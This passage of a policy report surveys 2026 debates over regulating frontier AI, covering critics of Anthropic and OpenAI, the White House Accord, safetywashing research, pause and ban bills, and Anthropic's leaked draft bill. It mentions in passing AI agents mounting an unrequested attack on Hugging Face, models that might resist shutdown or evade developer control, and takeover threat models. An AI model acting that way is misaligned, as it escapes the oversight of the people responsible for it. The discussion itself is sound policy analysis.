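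A rule can shut out open-weight models without mentioning them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers, close accounts and withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this, so a law requiring every developer to be able to shut its model down is in effect a ban on publishing weights. Supporters of such laws rely on the same fact, arguing that nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies. Openness also spreads power less widely than LeCun hopes because, as Amodei has argued, people still need a great deal of computing power to train and run the models.

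The recall problem does not trouble LeCun because he does not believe the danger is real. In 2023 he called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In October 2026 he told Fortune that he did not worry "at all" about extinction, and he blamed the Hugging Face attack on badly designed test environments (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

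LeCun gave a technical reason in TIME's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*, an interview from January 2024. He estimated that a large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens of text at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much. He concluded that models trained on text miss most of what a child learns about the physical world and will not reach human-level intelligence. Bytes are a crude measure of learning, since much of what a child sees is repetitive. A model could also be dangerous without understanding the world as a child does. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, from June 2026, Sacks himself put Anthropic's Mythos "at the level of a cyber weapon".

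LeCun has changed his mind about Amodei's motives. While at Meta, he wrote that Amodei was dishonest or corrupt, or believed that only he was enlightened enough to have access to AI. He also told Axios that chief executives have "a vested interest" in talking up the power of their products, as Capacity reported. In the Fortune interview he called Amodei deluded and crazy, but also honest, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*. If Amodei is honest, he is a Baptist in Yandle's sense. LeCun now blames effective altruism, which he thinks has made people in AI companies paranoid, though Amodei denies being an adherent.

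### "Go ahead"

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first pacing essay, Sacks told him and Altman in a post to "go ahead" and slow down. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* and *If they can't do it, step aside* quote parts of the post. Sacks wrote that he could not see what they saw in the lab, but that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported a decision to be responsible. He argued that they set the frontier and so needed nobody's permission. He objected to what else they wanted, including relief from antitrust law, an approval process and evaluators to police competitors. He wrote that making regulation a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail.

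Sacks takes the companies' warnings at face value here and asks why they don't act on them. If a developer believes its next model could cause a catastrophe, it has a reason to stop even if its rivals don't. Amodei answers that rivals would carry on and might be less careful. That answer is weaker coming from a company that has no idea how to handle the danger than from one that expects to handle it better than its rivals.

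Sacks is right that one company can delay its own model without an antitrust exemption. But he writes in his post that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for the companies "to agree not to build it", and they would want the exemption for that kind of agreement.

Sacks would rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay when defective products hurt people, instead of an approval agency. He argues that the risk of enormous damages after a serious cyberattack already gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to trade some raw power for reliability, which customers want anyway. Under liability, companies don't have to wait for approval, and the decision stays with the company, which knows the product best. He worries that an approval process would displace liability, and there is a precedent for this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that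 federal approval of a medical device blocked many claims by injured patients under state law. Amodei's November essay partly addresses this concern, because he does not want compliance to excuse a lack of reasonable care.

But liability is weakest for the disasters Amodei fears most. Courts act after the damage, a company cannot pay out more than it has, and victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model helped the attacker. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, compares Sacks's preference with a European Union rule that applies strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. The comparison is imperfect because the EU's AI Act also sets requirements in advance.

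Sacks would accept some rules. In the Bloomberg interview that ifeng relays, he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, that developers of unsafe models could face civil and even criminal cases. He also called transparency and audit standards a good idea if the auditors had no ties to AI companies. But two days later he said the country needed no new regulation, according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*. He may have meant that the standards should be voluntary; otherwise the two statements conflict.

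### Trump rejects new guardrails

President Trump was much more dismissive, posting on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that this was the third time in three days he had rejected calls for safety regulation. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that he called warnings that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX" and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He also described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China.

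The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) adds that Trump credited his administration with stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He could believe this and still think the risk of extinction is a hoax, but he was conceding that AI companies sometimes need to be stopped and proposing that the president decide when. Under that arrangement, companies could not know the rules in advance, and the rules might change with the next election.

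His allies were more guarded. Vice President Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse", but also that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had called for "rules and guardrails" but dismissed efforts to slow AI as impossible. Trump himself had signed an order in June setting up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share some advanced models with the government before release.

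### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

Later in September Trump said he would not allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown of AI development*. Sacks had just told the two leading developers they were free to slow down. Yet in June Sacks had said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". The country loses the same amount of time whether a regulator or a chief executive causes the delay.

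A voluntary slowdown could reduce the lead more than a wait for approval would. If models wait a month for approval while their developer trains the next ones, every release comes a month late, but the lag does not grow. If the developer adds a month to the training of each generation, it falls another month behind every time. Amodei wants to slow training as well as release, so the voluntary restraint Sacks accepts could do more harm in a race than the DMV-style approval process he opposes.

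Sacks could defend his position in several ways. A company can end its own pause within days if a Chinese rival catches up, while repealing a law may take years. Other American developers could also overtake the ones that slow down, and he told CBS News that companies unable to make their products safe should step aside for those who can. That reply is weaker if OpenAI and Anthropic really are a duopoly, because no other developer would be close behind them. He may also have been daring the companies to prove they were sincere. In his post, he said that slowing down would earn them goodwill, and that refusing would expose their campaign as a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". He showed Anthropic no goodwill when it announced in November that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, though the company announced the delay alongside the kind of demand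 for regulation that he had told it to drop.

His positions are consistent if he objects mainly to the government deciding and cares less about the delay itself. But then the race with China cannot be a strong reason for him to oppose regulation, since he would let two companies give up part of the lead on their own judgement. It is also unclear how much regulation has affected the race so far. Marcus argues in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap for reasons other than too much American regulation, and Kahn points out that China's own rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. Even if both are right, an approval agency could still do harm.

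Open access is also hard to combine with a race measured in months, because an American company that publishes the weights of its best model gives them to Chinese developers the same day. Sacks has treated openness as a competition for users, and Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 he wanted more American companies to join it. That position makes sense if the goal is for the world to build on American models, but much less sense for a model that he would describe as a cyber weapon.

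## The case that safety talk postpones binding law

Some critics fear that AI companies' own tests and promises will give governments a reason to put off stricter law. David Sacks has the opposite concern, that the companies' warnings will lead to too much regulation.

### Sincere people writing their own rules

Karpf (2026) replied to Amodei's first pacing essay with *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in Tech Policy Press five days later. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, though he does not believe this of Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. He writes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf concludes that the industry should not shape its own regulation even if its leaders mean well.

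He adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also says Anthropic can revise them if they get in its way. The first point proves little, because a sincere company would also recommend its own precautions. The second is stronger, because only a law can stop a company from changing its commitments. Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and in November he explicitly rejected relying on self-regulation. Karpf could still object that Amodei was outlining a law that would regulate his own company.

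Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, made a similar argument in The New Republic the day before Karpf. He called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but he also didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

One alternative is to enforce existing laws. Karpf cites Lina Khan, who says her former agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could be much more aggressive in enforcing the law and holding AI companies liable for harm. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include advertising a safety practice that a company does not follow. Trump also says the government has plenty of power over AI companies, so he and Khan disagree mainly about using it. But such enforcement usually follows misconduct and would not give anyone the right to inspect a model before release.

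The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, contrasts two events from 2024. The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which AI Now took as a sign that the government was following the industry's lead. Yet much of the industry fought SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, even though the bill covered only the largest developers and a narrow class of models. The contrast supports the critics' suspicion about the industry as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about any one company.

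### How a safety measure can stand in for a law

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines six technical practices that companies present as protecting the public. It borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing networks. A company can use technology to avoid an existing law, either by making violations harder to detect or by achieving the same result in a way the law does not cover. A company can also try to change what future law will require. Wu associated this second approach with lobbying, but Yew and Judge think technical work can serve the same purpose.

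Three of their practices concern existing privacy and copyright law. One is encryption. Privacy laws usually protect data that identifies people, and a company can argue that encrypted data no longer identifies them. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to find out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop, without showing each other their raw records. Another is decentralised training, in which a model learns on users' own devices and sends back only the resulting adjustments. The company can then argue that it never collected the data.

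The third is synthetic data, meaning data generated by an AI model. A company can argue that this data belongs to no author and describes no real person. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as avoiding copyright infringement, but up to 14 percent of Firefly's training data may have come from Midjourney, a model trained on real images.

The other three practices bear more directly on frontier AI, and one of them is releasing models openly. Google asked the European Union in 2021 to exempt open-source software from its AI Act, and the final law does so in part. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for similar exceptions in SB 1047. LeCun defends openness as a protection against concentrated power, but it can also let companies avoid legal duties. That gives them a reason to define "open" broadly, and critics dispute whether Meta's Llama models qualify.

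Yew and Judge's most important example is evaluation, the testing that safety frameworks depend on. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they also say the science of testing is young. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei called the field's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that the claim of rigour makes voluntary frameworks look sufficient, while the claim of immaturity counts against binding rules. Companies then fund more research on testing, which adds to the frameworks' credibility.

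A company can consistently claim that a test is good enough to guide its own precautions but too unsettled to write into a statute that legislators will find hard to amend. But it should be able to say how mature the test must be before it belongs in law. Otherwise, the company could use the same argument to postpone legislation indefinitely.

The last practice is alignment, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where one model judges another's answers against written principles. Yew and Judge worry that calling this process automatic hides the people whose labour the models still depend on. They also think this description makes it harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

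Yew and Judge show how a company could use each of these practices against regulation, but they do not show that regulators gave way. They also do not claim that any of the practices fails to protect people. The European case is mixed. Google also argued in 2021 that privacy techniques would stop it from giving regulators direct access to some datasets, but the final Act contains no explicit exemption for them.

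Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell value evidence, but they note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that people protecting the tobacco industry around 1965, and fossil fuels around 1985, called for more of it to delay regulation. Waiting also gives a growing industry time to gain political influence, so by the time legislators know what to do, they may no longer be able to do it. The three would begin with rules that help governments find and study risks. Governments don't need a mature science of testing before adopting such rules, which help to create one. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which is partly a law of this kind, so Amodei's argument about immature science did not lead the company to oppose every binding rule.

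### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product or capability work, or an empty promise, as a contribution to safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions that would make this easy, asking whether a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard test of a safety property, mostly shows how capable the model is. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction risk, so this criticism came from people who took the largest dangers seriously.

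They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results that varied most across the models. The score of model *i* is Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ, where Bᵢⱼ is its rescaled result on test *j* and wⱼ is the weight of that test. The score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' results.

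They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is the same, zero means there is no consistent relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The researchers called anything below 40 percent low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

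| Property tested | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting people's attempts to get past refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding bias in ambiguous questions | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
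| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability and computing power. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on TruthfulQA and announce a safety improvement without having done any safety work. As a real example, they cite Google DeepMind, which reported results from one part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. That part asks questions whose answers are clear from the context, and BBQ's creators included it only for comparison. Scores on it had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

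The study does not show that such claims are dishonest. Ren and colleagues attribute them to public relations, but also to researchers who describe their work as safety to win grants, and to a habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research. A high correlation doesn't make an improvement worthless either, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect. Ren and colleagues object to the company taking credit for progress that would have happened anyway.

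The results are also weaker evidence against safety frameworks than the term "safetywashing" implies. The frameworks rely heavily on tests for dangerous abilities. On WMDP, the benchmark closest to those tests, more capable models scored much worse, so a company could not improve its score just by building a more capable model.

Later critics have focused more on what happens after a test. Yew and Judge's objection applies even to a perfect benchmark, because an accurate warning does not oblige anyone to act on it. Deepak P. had already argued in *AI Safety* (2024) that safety talk can give exploitative systems a "veneer of safety" and that it had pushed some regulation in undesirable directions.

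### What the White House Accord can enforce

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that others, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

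Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and so would an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members would receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

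A company that did all this would be under more scrutiny than one that only tested itself. But the Accord is not legally enforceable, and it doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies would develop standards together at regular meetings. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Khan's approach might give the Accord a little legal force, because the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that publicly claimed to follow it and then ignored it.

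The Accord resembles what the critics expected, but it is harder to show that it postponed a law. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the text allows for governments to turn its measures into law later, and the companies commit to them either way. Trump had rejected new guardrails two weeks before he signed it, so he was unlikely to back a strict law then. Senators from both parties were still negotiating a bill in November, and Amodei published his most detailed proposal for binding rules two months after signing. The Accord could still weaken support for that bill if legislators think the problem is under control.

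Better evidence of industry pressure comes from earlier in the year. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Trump's June order on early access to models allowed 30 days for voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, a change Politico called a victory for the industry. The companies got a weaker arrangement than the White House had first drafted, though review was voluntary in both versions.

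Voluntary arrangements can leave AI developers less free than the term suggests. According to an account on the Economic Security Project's website, OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. After the Commerce Department's June order, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models stayed offline for 18 days, until the company agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. But outsiders have no published standard to which they could hold either the companies or the government.

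Voluntary plans can also lapse once the threat of regulation passes. The New Republic, in an article about Amodei, recalls that a few European oil producers published somewhat plausible plans to cut oil and gas production before the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, apparently because they feared governments would require cuts. Governments never enforced cuts, and the industry later abandoned most of its climate plans. The magazine treats the AI companies' proposals as a different case, but the oil example shows why critics want a law while the companies still say they would welcome one.

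### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made this argument with two colleagues in March 2023, in response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and left out the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also wanted regulation, starting with requirements for companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media.

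The view soon spread. That June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. An opinion article in Undark suggested a motive, arguing that it costs companies far less to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to deal with immediate harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. Both steps need evidence. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment by itself, and the investment may have made people worry more about existential risk. In another version, companies use future risks to steer public debate. But the companies' recent statements also show strong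 concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic AI risk makes people less worried about the harms AI causes now. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its possible benefits. They then compared how worried people were about different dangers. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

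Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms, contrary to what the simplest form of the distraction claim predicts.

Finding no reduction in concern is informative only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. If each experiment had 3,600 participants in three equal groups, the difference between two groups' average levels of concern would have a standard error of √(2/1,200), or about 0.04 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). Such an experiment would usually detect a drop of a little more than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. It could miss a smaller drop, and reading a few headlines may not have the same effect as following years of news coverage.

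The experiments are much weaker evidence about legislators and funders. A person can worry about extinction and discrimination at once, but an hour of a committee's time or a research grant usually goes to one or the other. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, in a University of Zurich statement. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Records of hearings, budgets and lobbying would be better evidence on those questions.

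A law can also neglect present harms because its scope excludes them, even if nobody has been distracted from them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI had asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. The exemptions that Anthropic cites against the charge of capture have a similar drawback, because a law limited to a few frontier companies does nothing about a hiring program or facial recognition system that uses a less powerful model.

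## The case that the companies' caution is too weak

Some critics share Amodei's fears but think his remedy is too weak, and they disagree about what should replace it. Some want stricter laws but would let developers keep building. Others want developers to stop until they can show the next models will be safe. A third group wants a permanent ban on AI that people could not control.

### Stricter law, a halt or a ban

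The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would regulate frontier AI without stopping it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as acceptably mitigated when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a developer that met this test could keep building. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks Congress should now go further than this bill.

People who want a halt doubt that anyone can judge that balance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to Amodei's November essay the day it appeared, arguing that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes their warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

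Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, called Amodei's waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The earlier example, in which each generation of models halves the build time of the next, gives his claim some support. Ten generations with 90-day waits between them would take about 39 months, compared with 60 months at a steady six months each. Progress would still speed up unless the agency used its power to lengthen the wait.

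PauseAI, a campaign that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, calls for a much longer halt. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that the world should "shut it all down". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that developers grow models through training instead of designing them, so they cannot choose the goals a model ends up with. They expect that a system much smarter than people, with goals nobody chose, would kill everyone. They suggest international monitoring of anyone who owns more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. The Hugging Face attack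 partly supports their claim about goals, since nobody had asked the agents to carry it out, but it does not show that smarter systems would kill everyone.

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

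The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition might cover models already on sale. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

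Even the narrower definition goes beyond Casar's call to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", because a system could outperform people and still obey them. Unlike Altman's approach, this bill would not let the gap between machines and people widen as confidence in safety measures grew. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

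### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

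Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him calling this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which puts him closer to campaigners for a halt than to campaigners for a permanent ban.

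There is good evidence that he was sincere. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company. He still has a stake in OpenAI, but attacking both companies was unlikely to raise its value. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore better evidence of insiders' fears than of misconduct.

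Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, largely agreed with Coxon in public. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His admission is in some ways more damaging than Coxon's accusation, because finding such a plan is close to his job. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, both men distinguished future self-improving systems from current models, and Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

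Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that Coxon's warning had also jolted some lawmakers in Congress. But her sources thought the only safety bill with a chance before 2027 was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing, and Cruz had dismissed efforts to slow AI as impossible.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately among lawmakers. The bill would require large frontier developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces these ideas to the framework that Anthropic published in June.

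Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's report. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out other harms, such as fraud.

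Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft included no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

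Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on this scale. Since the test concerns what a model might do next, a small incident could still reveal a large enough risk. But the dangers Amodei describes would be hard to call "imminent". In September he was worried about what a swarm of agents might do in six to twelve months, and a model that helps build a dangerous successor may do no direct damage.

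Developers would choose and pay their outside evaluators, though the payment could not depend on the result. The evaluators would have to register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves. Commerce could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stricter standard would need a new act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act would let the government write such rules. Bullock warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to sell developers the "least bothersome audits".

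The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would not affect child-safety and civil-rights laws. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state laws, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

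### Why safety advocates objected

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He argued that it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. State courts have general powers to order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and the draft would remove some of those powers and give the federal government only a very narrow one. Soares also said the draft would make it harder for a court to block an AI that threatened all humanity. It's hard to say how much protection the public would lose, because courts have hardly tested these powers on frontier models.

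In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected to the timing of the draft bill. He thought Anthropic was trying to get state laws overridden while Republicans still controlled Congress, and was offering some transparency but little enforcement in return. He concluded that the company feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

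Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, judged the draft by Anthropic's own standard. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law, as The Star's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports. In its framework, the company said that the federal law should at least match the strongest measures proposed there. Bores argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, so by that standard the draft should not have overridden any state law.

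Bullock was kinder at first, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with offering more than other frontier developers had. He liked its rules on evaluators' access to information, and Hashim praised its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Bullock also suggested that the weak parts might have an innocent explanation, since a president hostile to one AI company could easily abuse broad powers to set standards or shut models down. Anthropic had reason to worry, because the Pentagon had banned it in February and Commerce had forced its best models offline in June. But that worry does not explain why Anthropic would also stop state courts from suspending a model.

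### Anthony Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him at length. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see what the June framework might look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. He added that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, because some ideas, including those in Amodei's first pacing essay, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to write them into law.

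He agreed that the wording on state laws needed to change. The new version would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He pointed out that the draft already preserved injured people's right to sue under state common law. He said that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass a law that limited neither state nor federal regulation.

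Cimino defended the court's role because he thought the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse. He accepted that the standard should not be so high that nobody ever used the power, which he compared to the government's powers in urgent workplace-safety cases. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz replied that even in workplace-safety cases, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the company. He thinks AI needs a faster procedure because some mistakes would be irreversible. He wants the government to suspend the model first and let the company challenge the order quickly in court. This would give a hostile president more power over AI companies. He takes that risk seriously, but he argues that the government already acts this way, as it did in June, and that a formal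 procedure would be better.

Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model, unless the final wording distinguishes suspensions from export restrictions. The June order, for example, formally limited foreign nationals' access but worked as a suspension.

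In his November essay, Amodei asked for much more than the draft bill contained, including a federal law that would leave states largely free to adopt stronger protections. Bullock does not believe that Anthropic's leaders wanted a strong bill all along and circulated a weak one by mistake. As a test, he proposed that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

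### Selling shares in a dangerous company

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. An October article in Common Dreams argued that a company should not disclose a risk of catastrophe and then sell shares before a public authority can evaluate the risk or stop deployment. The article cited a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown.

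The argument starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this privilege on the understanding that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. But nobody can compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. Its shareholders' expected loss is at most $20 billion, while the expected damage is $500 billion, so investors could find the gamble attractive even though it is terrible for everyone else.

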